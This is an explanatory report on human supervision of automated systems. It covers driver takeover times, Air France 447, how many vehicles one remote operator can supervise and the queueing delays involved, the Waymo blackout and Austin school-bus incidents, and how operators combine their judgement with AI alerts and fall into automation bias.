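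*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured two parts of the takeover separately in 540 simulated takeovers. Drivers needed an average of 3.12 seconds to press the button to take over, and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The time to press the button ranged from about 2 to 5.6 seconds, and neither visibility nor the distance to the car ahead had a significant effect on it. The time to regain control varied much more, from almost nothing to 21.2 seconds. Measuring only the time to press the button would therefore have left out more than half of the average takeover time and most of the variation.

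In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips from real roads of 364 drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems that require them to watch the road. They analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, usually by a fraction of a second. Many of these takeovers began with the driver's own judgment rather than a request from the car.

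Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

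The drivers may still have responded well. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, the time to collision rises only when the driver is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than *c*²/*s*. With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres a second, that is 3.3 metres per second squared. Half that braking, if sustained, would be just enough to avoid a collision, but the time to collision would keep falling. Because Wang and Zhou selected cases in which the gap was still closing, some further decline was to be expected. Their data are most useful on the last step of a takeover, since these drivers were supposed to be watching the road already. They estimate that the median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve and that about a quarter had not resolved after five seconds.

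### Why the slow tail matters more than the median

Takeover times are skewed, with most people taking a few seconds and some taking far longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose that the median takeover time, up to the driver's first input, is 3 seconds and that the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. The share of people who need more than *t* seconds is then

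1 − Φ(ln(*t*/3) / 0.5)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. About 15% of people need more than 5 seconds, 4.5% need more than 7, and 0.8% need more than 10. At 100 km/h the car covers 139 metres in 5 seconds and 194 metres in 7.

In the lorry example, the typical driver starts braking with 2 seconds to spare, but 15% of drivers start too late. Drivers have to start braking within 5 seconds because the car needs the rest of the 7-second budget to stop. A designer who compared takeover times with the full 7 seconds would expect only 4.5% of drivers to be too late.

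Suppose a new warning sound cuts the median to 2.5 seconds but confuses some people, raising the standard deviation of the logarithms to 0.7. The typical driver is faster, but 16% now need more than 5 seconds, and the share who need more than 10 seconds triples to 2.4%. Someone who compared only the medians would recommend the new sound. Under the original assumptions, the designer would have to allow 9.6 seconds before the first input, more than three times the median, to leave no more than 1% of drivers too late. In *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton told The Engineer that the challenge is to accommodate the full range of response times.

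The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. They imply a mean of 3.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.8, and Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading averaged 3.6 seconds, also with a standard deviation of 1.8. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their data better than a normal one, but those data were averages for whole conditions, so they do not establish the shape of the distribution for individuals. The calculation also treats a person's takeover time as fixed, although people hurry when they see an emergency. The formula is least reliable for the longest takeover times, when a driver may be asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may depend on times beyond the 99.999th percentile, which no experiment with a few dozen alert volunteers can measure.

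### Air France 447

A pilot can also take over within seconds and still lose the aircraft. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, described such a case in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The copilot who was flying said he had the controls and began correcting a roll to the right. He also raised the nose sharply, which set off a brief stall warning about four seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

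Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds". Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, while the copilot who was flying kept raising the nose. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

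This takeover took less than four seconds if measured, as is usual in driving research, by the time to the first deliberate input. The copilots noticed the disconnection immediately and one of them acted, but they did not yet understand what had happened. The climb then gave them a second problem to understand. According to the BEA, their failure to make sense of the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation made each other worse.

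The original fault was temporary, and all three airspeed displays recovered after about a minute, although they failed again once the aircraft had stalled. If the crew had held a suitable pitch and thrust until the displays recovered, as the procedure required, they would probably have kept control. Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings had stayed fairly close to their flight paths, even though the BEA found that they also tended not to use the emergency procedure.

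The cockpit displays and alarms made the situation harder to understand. The crew received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's inputs, disappeared and reappeared, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. Later, the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid. Lowering the nose made the data valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

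The autopilot was conventional software, but much of this could happen with AI. Bad sensor data can make an AI system hand over control, and the operator may then have to rely on the same data. An alarm can signal that automation has stopped without indicating why, and functions still running can give misleading advice. Better pilots would not fully solve the problem, since the BEA considered the initial surprise normal for any crew. The BEA also criticised the safety case for assuming that a crew would first stabilise the aircraft and then diagnose the fault quickly enough to find the right procedure. When the crew could not stabilise the aircraft, they could not diagnose the fault either. A designer who lists "the operator takes over" as a safeguard against AI failure makes much the same assumption.

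Other parts of the flight 447 case apply less well to AI. The autopilot detected a problem and disconnected with a loud warning, whereas an AI system that misreads a scene may continue without warning. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the recorded sensor data, or was recorded late or incorrectly. They could not tell which component was at fault, but in such cases the driver may have to notice the danger unaided. The copilots on flight 447 also created most of the danger with their own inputs and would have done better to do less, whereas a driver approaching a stationary lorry must brake or steer.

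### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to warn people earlier. Experiments generally find that people who have more time to take over respond more slowly but more smoothly. Researchers do not agree on how much time is enough. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* notes that some experiments tested 5 or 6 seconds and others 7 or 8. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, including one in which anything under 7 seconds was judged too short for a fully distracted driver and another in which 10 seconds was thought adequate. They declined to recommend a safe figure based on averages.

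*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, reports real-car tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Almost nobody could respond in that time, so the driver's only real protection was to be watching already.

To warn drivers earlier, the AI must predict sooner that it will reach its limits. In the lorry example, giving drivers 10 seconds to start braking instead of 5 would mean detecting the lorry from 333 metres away instead of 194. At that distance the system would probably make more mistakes about what is in the road, and so issue more unnecessary requests. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They suggest adapting the time budget to the driver by predicting how long that person will need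 and adding a buffer. This could spare an attentive driver some needless early requests, but the car would have to monitor the driver, and unusually slow responses are probably the hardest to predict.

The system can also have a fallback, an action that puts it in a safe state if the operator does not respond. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's supervision. According to the text hosted by MarkLines, such a car must be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly to a request. As soon as it issues the request, it must also switch off any built-in display the driver was using for something else, which helps the driver notice the request and reorient. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on these emergency manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

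An automatic fallback makes the slowest takeovers less dangerous, because a driver who needs 20 seconds finds the car stopped or slowing down. But a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. From 130 km/h, braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes 9 seconds and 163 metres, and the car has to steer safely throughout, possibly with the same faulty sensors that caused the takeover request. The manufacturer may therefore need to install backup sensors, brakes and steering. In an aircraft, the nearest equivalent to stopping is holding a safe pitch and thrust, which gives the crew time to think but cannot last indefinitely.

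Another approach is to keep the person active, so that they have less to catch up on. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, drivers who had to monitor the road took over in an estimated 1.62 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds for drivers who were allowed to do something else. But having to watch the road removes most of the convenience of automation, because the driver gains little free time. Drivers told to monitor the road may also fail to do so, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 showed. A less restrictive rule would forbid handheld devices but let drivers read or watch films on a mounted screen. Zhang and colleagues recommend this where takeovers may be urgent, and their results suggest it would shorten takeovers by about a second on average, though it would do little for a driver who has fallen asleep.

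Finally, engineers can design a system that never needs an urgent takeover. The system must either handle every situation in which it is allowed to operate or reach a safe state by itself, with a person helping only afterwards. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and UN News (2026) reports that they must also have their safety management audited and monitor how the vehicles perform on the road. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that regulators should still clarify the role of any "fallback user" and should not shift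 responsibility to the user while the system is driving.

This removes the slow tail of takeover times, but it demands the most of the manufacturer, which can no longer rely on a driver to catch what the system misses. Until the system can handle more situations, it will have to operate in fewer places or stop more often. While it is stopped, its passengers have to wait, and the traffic behind may have to as well. The remote operator who gets the vehicle moving again has more time than a driver facing a lorry, but may have several other vehicles waiting for help.

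## How many AI systems one operator can supervise

How long a stopped vehicle waits for a remote operator depends largely on how many other vehicles that operator supervises. Human factors researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of automated vehicles or systems that one person can supervise adequately. They first estimated it for ground robots and later for drones. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft under various levels of automation.

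### The basic formula

The estimate starts from two times. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. While one vehicle runs on its own, the operator can attend to others, and there is room in the neglect time for *NT*/*IT* of them. Adding the original vehicle gives

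*FO = NT/IT + 1*

If a drone flies itself for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is five. Software that doubles the neglect time raises the fan-out to nine, as does a control panel that halves the interaction time.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that the formula assumes that vehicles need help one at a time and that the operator responds instantly and always attends to the vehicle that needs it. The formula also treats all vehicles as identical. Switching between different types takes time, but in their simulation mixed teams sometimes did better than uniform ones if the mix left the operator less busy.

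An operator with five of these drones would be busy for the whole mission. Utilisation is the fraction of time an operator spends on tasks, and with *N* vehicles it is *N* × *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*), which equals *N*/*FO*. The basic fan-out is therefore the number of vehicles at which utilisation reaches 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when utilisation was above 70%. To stay below 70%, the operator could supervise at most three drones. Utilisation is a cruder measure than workload because it counts a minute of easy work the same as a minute of hard work.

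### Time that vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell added three kinds of waiting to the formula. A vehicle waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out a new route for it. It waits in a queue if the operator is busy with another vehicle. And it waits if the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs anything. The extended formula is

*FO = NT / (IT + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA) + 1*

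where *WTQ* is a wait in the queue, *WTSA* is a wait caused by lost situation awareness, and Σ means adding up all the waits of that kind. The interaction wait is already part of *IT*. If each drone in the example also waits 20 seconds in the queue and 40 seconds for the operator to notice it, the fan-out falls from five to three.

The extended formula counts some of the operator's time twice. During a queue wait the operator is working on another vehicle, so the same time counts as interaction with one vehicle and as waiting for the other. The waits also depend on how many vehicles the operator has, so waits measured with four vehicles do not apply to two or ten. Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula to set an upper limit, not to predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

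In one experiment, 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. One group worked from a table of text and another from a graphical timeline. For a third group, the software also flagged busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes to relieve them. The fourth group worked under management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

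In the busier of two half-hour sessions, including waiting time lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the group. The smallest reduction, 36%, was for management by exception, though even that might be expected to be close to zero. Lost situation awareness accounted for most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. The group with schedule suggestions, which were designed to prevent overload, became fixated on perfecting the timetable and neglected the drones. This contributed to overload late in the session, when several difficult problems arrived together and long queues formed.

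The percentages are rough because each group had only three people. The researchers also inferred lost awareness from a lack of mouse clicks, so a participant who was studying the map without clicking while a drone needed help would have counted as unaware of it. Still, the experiment shows why a vehicle should alert the operator when it needs help. If it does so reliably, the operator no longer has to spot the problem unaided, and most of the remaining delay is time spent waiting in the queue.

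### Why a busy operator answers slowly

Nehme and Cummings describe a model in which requests join a line and the operator handles them one at a time, like a single cashier. Suppose that requests arrive at random, independently of each other, and that handling times average 20 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long.

A new request has to wait for the operator to deal with the requests already there, and then takes 20 seconds itself. If there are *L* requests ahead of it on average, the mean time to an answer is *T* = 20 + 20*L*. In any stable queue, *L* equals the arrival rate multiplied by *T*, and the arrival rate multiplied by 20 seconds is the utilisation, *ρ*. So *T* = 20 + *ρT*, which gives

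*T = 20 / (1 − ρ)*

The chance that an answer takes longer than *t* seconds is e^(−(1 − *ρ*)*t*/20).

| Utilisation | Requests per minute | Mean time to an answer | Chance of more than 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 40 s | 22% |
| 70% | 2.1 | 67 s | 41% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 200 s | 74% |

An operator who is busy 90% of the time instead of 70% handles only 29% more requests, but the average time to an answer triples. In a time-critical job, idle time keeps the answers prompt, though a manager who sees an operator idle for 30% of a shift may think there is room for more vehicles.

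A few long requests can greatly increase waiting times even if the average handling time stays the same. If 98% of requests take about 8 seconds and the other 2% take ten minutes, the average is still 20 seconds. But at 70% utilisation, the mean wait before the operator starts on a request rises from 47 seconds to about seven minutes, because everyone behind a ten-minute case has to wait for it. Long cases do occur, as when a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a student pedestrian. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Waymo assigns collisions to a specialist team, which should also stop them from delaying simpler requests.

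Delays are much shorter when operators share a single queue of requests. With ten operators, each busy 90% of the time, the mean time to an answer is 33 seconds instead of 200, because a long case occupies only one of the ten. The table therefore overstates the delays at a company with a large pool of operators.

But a pool offers much less protection when requests arrive together, as they do in a storm or a power cut. Ten operators who need 20 seconds per request can handle 30 requests a minute. At a normal load of 21 a minute, they are busy 70% of the time. If an outage triples requests to 63 a minute for ten minutes, the backlog grows by 33 a minute to 330, and the last vehicle in the queue waits 11 minutes. Once requests return to normal, the operators can reduce the backlog by only nine a minute, so clearing it takes another 37 minutes. Average utilisation for the day would rise only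 from 70% to 71%, so the event would barely show in a daily report.

Real emergencies are probably worse than this, because requests also become harder to answer and stopped vehicles get in the way of others, which then need help too.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Waymo's cars drive themselves and send a question to a remote agent when a situation is ambiguous. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. Software matches each question with a free agent certified to answer that type, and the agent then returns to the pool. Agents do not watch particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

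That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, although some vehicles are always parked or charging. If all 43 were on the road and each asked a 20-second question about once every 20 minutes, the agents would be busy 70% of the time. The fleet has probably grown since then. In November 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) described almost 3,000 vehicles as nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owned, which implies a total of about 3,900.

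On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The checks had worked well in smaller outages, but this one caused a spike in requests and a backlog.

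According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

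Besides delaying passengers, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. The city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline had its own queue, which filled up at the same time and for the same reason.

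A rough calculation suggests that the total workload was not the problem. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. If every crossing had required a 20-second answer, that would have been about 39 hours of work, which the 70 agents Waymo reported two months later could have done in well under an hour. So the requests must have come very close together, taken much longer than 20 seconds each, or gone to only a fraction of the agents. Cars may also have sent repeated requests. Waymo has not published the figures that would show which explanation is right.

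Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two are hard to separate, because the software determined how often the cars requested help. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for agents who handle each car's request separately.

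Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. An internal alert now warns staff when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to contact an agent at a dark light, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This shortens the queue more than hiring a few more agents would, but it also removes a check that the company had considered worthwhile. It is also designed for power cuts, and the next surge may come from a flood or a failed mobile network.

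### A wrong answer in Austin

A prompt answer can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

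The car then sent remote assistance the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Meanwhile, four cars with human drivers passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, but nobody was hurt.

Fan-out formulas omit this kind of failure because they assume that an interaction restores the vehicle to acceptable performance. In Austin, the car was already behaving correctly, and the interaction made its behavior worse. Waiting longer for an answer would have been safer, at least until the bus had left. The error rate also matters more as the fleet grows. If a company handled 400,000 requests a week and its agents were right 99.9% of the time, the cars would receive 400 wrong answers a week.

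The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent said no. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. The agent also had to understand an unfamiliar street from scratch, which resembles the out-of-the-loop problem in a takeover. Waymo evaluates its agents on correctness and handling time. Shorter handling times let each agent serve more cars but leave less time to look at the scene.

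Robotaxi companies usually respond to worries about bad advice by saying that the car makes the final decision and will reject anything unsafe. This is plausible when an agent suggests a path, but much less convincing when the car asks what something is. The car can check a suggested path for obstacles with its own sensors. But it asked about the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

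These findings are preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB has since expanded the investigation to include a case in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March.

Remote agents are only part of the wider problem with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software over a defect that could make cars stop or slow for a school bus and then pass it. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre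 reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citation since March.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote operators. His office published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey is a critic of the industry, and the report's language is often severe, but his office also published the companies' letters, so readers can check the report against them.

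All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Waymo, which gave the fullest defence, told Markey in its letter that the raw number of requests was immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time and that the exact figures were trade secrets. Waymo is right that a raw count could mislead, but it has not published the figures that would show how close the system is to a backlog: how many questions agents answer, how long the answers take and how many questions arrive in the busiest hour. It reported only that the average answer arrives in "a matter of seconds", which gives little information about the slowest answers.

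The companies also differed in the communication delay between vehicle and operator, and in what the operator can do. The delays below are one-way, and are measurements and estimates the companies reported, not limits they had set.

| Company | One-way delay | Can operators drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | No |
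| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, except for a 2 mph tool never used outside training |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |

When an operator gives advice, these delays are small compared with the time the operator needs to read and answer a question, and tiny compared with a wait in a backlog. They matter more when someone steers remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

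Tesla is the only one of the seven whose operators can drive its cars this way. The company described direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, after the software checks the quality of the connection. A remote driver has to attend continuously to one car, so the fan-out is one during the manoeuvre.

Waymo was the only company with operators overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office argued that distance adds delay and that foreign drivers may not know American traffic rules. Waymo replied that network quality matters more than distance and that it trains these agents on local road rules. The extra tenth of a second probably makes little difference when an agent is giving advice. Knowledge of the rules is a more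 serious concern, but the Austin case is poor evidence for it because that agent was in Michigan.

Markey had also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Zoox said its crash reports to NHTSA would mention any such role. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, listed no events and answered that its specialists only give advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) adds that a lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. The Austin car's software was also supposed to reject unsafe advice.

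Zoox came closest to describing how to manage the queue. It monitors its operators' workload in real time and, if necessary, calls in more operators, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This last measure could have shortened the San Francisco backlog if Waymo had taken it soon after 5 p.m.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on fan-out, said the San Francisco blackout showed the need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). When Markey's report came out, his office announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The bill would set standards for where operators work, their qualifications and connection delay, and would require companies to report more. The announcement did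 not mention a limit on how many vehicles may share an operator or how long a vehicle may wait for an answer.

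## How operators combine their own judgment with AI advice

An operator who has enough time can still make the wrong decision, and AI advice can make that more or less likely. In Austin, the robotaxi had responded correctly to the school bus until a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. In other cases, an operator who is right changes a decision to match an AI that is wrong. To avoid both mistakes, the operator and the AI need a way to settle disagreements in favour of whichever is right.

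### Two imperfect detectors

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how a person or machine sorts cases into dangerous and harmless on uncertain evidence. For example, an air traffic controller estimates how close two aircraft will come. Pairs that will come too close usually look more alarming than pairs that won't, but some harmless pairs look alarming too. If the evidence for each group follows a bell curve, the two curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance.

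The controller also needs a threshold for how alarming the evidence must be before they treat a case as dangerous. With the threshold halfway between the two curves, a detector with a d′ of 1 catches 69% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 31% of harmless cases. At a d′ of 2.3, it catches 87% and gives a false alarm in 13%. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but causes more false alarms, without changing sensitivity.

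The best threshold depends on how common danger is and on what each mistake costs. If a share *p* of cases are dangerous, the controller should report a danger when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one, where

*β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)*

An AI alert makes danger more probable, so the controller should need less evidence of their own. If the AI catches a share *H* of dangers and gives false alarms in a share *F* of harmless cases, an alert multiplies the evidence threshold *β* by *F*/*H*. The absence of an alert raises *β*, multiplying it by (1 − *F*)/(1 − *H*).

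*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which the operator and the AI each have a d′ of 1, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and half of all cases are dangerous. The thresholds in the table come from that paper and are measured in standard deviations from the halfway point. The percentages follow from the thresholds.

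| Operator's situation | Best threshold | Dangers reported | Harmless cases reported as dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | −0.69 | 88% | 58% |
| AI raises an alert | −1.32 | 97% | 79% |
| AI is silent | +0.31 | 57% | 21% |

Across all cases, the operator with AI still catches 88% of dangers but gives false alarms in 45% of harmless cases instead of 58%. To get this benefit, the operator has to treat the same radar picture differently depending on whether the AI has raised an alert.

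### When most alerts are false

In most safety-critical work, danger is far rarer than in that example. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and an AI catches 95% of dangers and gives false alarms in 2% of harmless cases. This is a very good detector, with a d′ of about 3.7. In 100,000 cases, it catches 95 of the 100 dangers and gives false alarms in 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of its 2,093 alerts, or about 4.5%, are real.

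An operator with several minutes can investigate each alert, but one with a few seconds has to act or dismiss it after a glance. If a false alarm did as much harm as a miss, the operator should act only on evidence at least 21 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one, because there are 21 false alerts for every real one. Suppose the operator can distinguish real dangers from false alerts with a d′ of 1 after a glance and 2.3 after a proper look. Under this rule, the operator would act on 43% of the real dangers the AI flagged after a proper look, but would almost always ignore the AI after a glance, acting on only about one real danger in 180.

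A miss is usually much worse than a false alarm. An operator who has no time to check alerts should act on every one if a miss is more than 21 times as bad as an unnecessary action. An air traffic controller can often do this, because turning an airliner unnecessarily uses only a little fuel, provided that the turn doesn't create a new conflict. A warship's crew can't fire at an approaching aircraft on every alert, because firing unnecessarily would do too much harm.

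Researchers distinguish between two ways of depending on an alerting system. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) defines compliance as turning quickly to an alert and starting to respond, and reliance as attending to other tasks while the system is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. Intensive care nurses can face 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes, and research cited by Conklin and colleagues found that frequent false alarms slow the response to real ones.

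Misses mainly reduce reliance. An operator who discovers that the AI overlooked a danger may start checking everything by hand and lose the time the AI was supposed to save. In the example, this would usually be a mistake, because a danger is present in only about one of every 20,000 cases where the AI gives no alert. The operator can reasonably rely on the AI when it gives no alert, while still doubting almost every alert it does give.

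A designer can make alerts more believable by raising the AI's threshold, but the AI will then miss more dangers. In this example, raising the threshold until half of the alerts are real would reduce the share of dangers the detector catches from 95% to about 69%. The operator would have more reason to comply with an alert but less reason to rely on silence as a sign of safety.

### The most that two detectors can achieve

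Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the highest sensitivity that an operator and an alerting system can reach together. Their results closely fit the formula

*d′ = √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 · d′H · d′A)*

where *d′H* is the human's sensitivity and *d′A* is the AI's. Two detectors at 2.3 can reach 3.0 together. A person at 1 and an AI at 2.3 can reach only about 2.4, barely more than the AI alone. Douer and Meyer's preprint prints the last term with both sensitivities squared, but this is a mistake. It would give two detectors at 2.3 a combined sensitivity of 1.5, far below the 3.0 in the preprint's own table.

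The formula is an approximation, and it fails when one detector is less than 0.3 times as sensitive as the other. It then gives the pair a lower sensitivity than the better detector alone, although the pair could always do as well by ignoring the worse one. The formula also assumes that the detectors make independent errors. A controller and an AI that use the same radar data will probably make some of the same mistakes, so they gain less from working together than the formula predicts.

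People usually fall short of this limit. In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, participants who scored 1 on their own reached only 2.0 with an aid that scored 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the aid. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed earlier experiments and found that people tend to give too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on tasks of varying difficulty with aids of varying reliability. Participants fell furthest below the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped them most.

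*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people sought help more often in difficult tasks and that the help influenced them more. People apparently rely more on an aid when they need it more, but they don't increase their reliance enough.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it (an error of omission). In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a tool that identified conflicts several minutes ahead. When the tool failed near the end of the session, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had worked without it.

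Omission is more likely when an operator is busy with other tasks and when the automation has worked consistently well, according to research that Conklin and colleagues cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

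An operator can follow wrong advice without being biased. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the operator alone is right 70% of the time, an operator who can't tell when the AI is wrong should always follow it, and will be wrong 5% of the time. The operator is biased only if they give the AI more weight than its record and their own evidence justify. To measure bias, researchers therefore have to compare how often people follow wrong advice with how often they reject correct advice.

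Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

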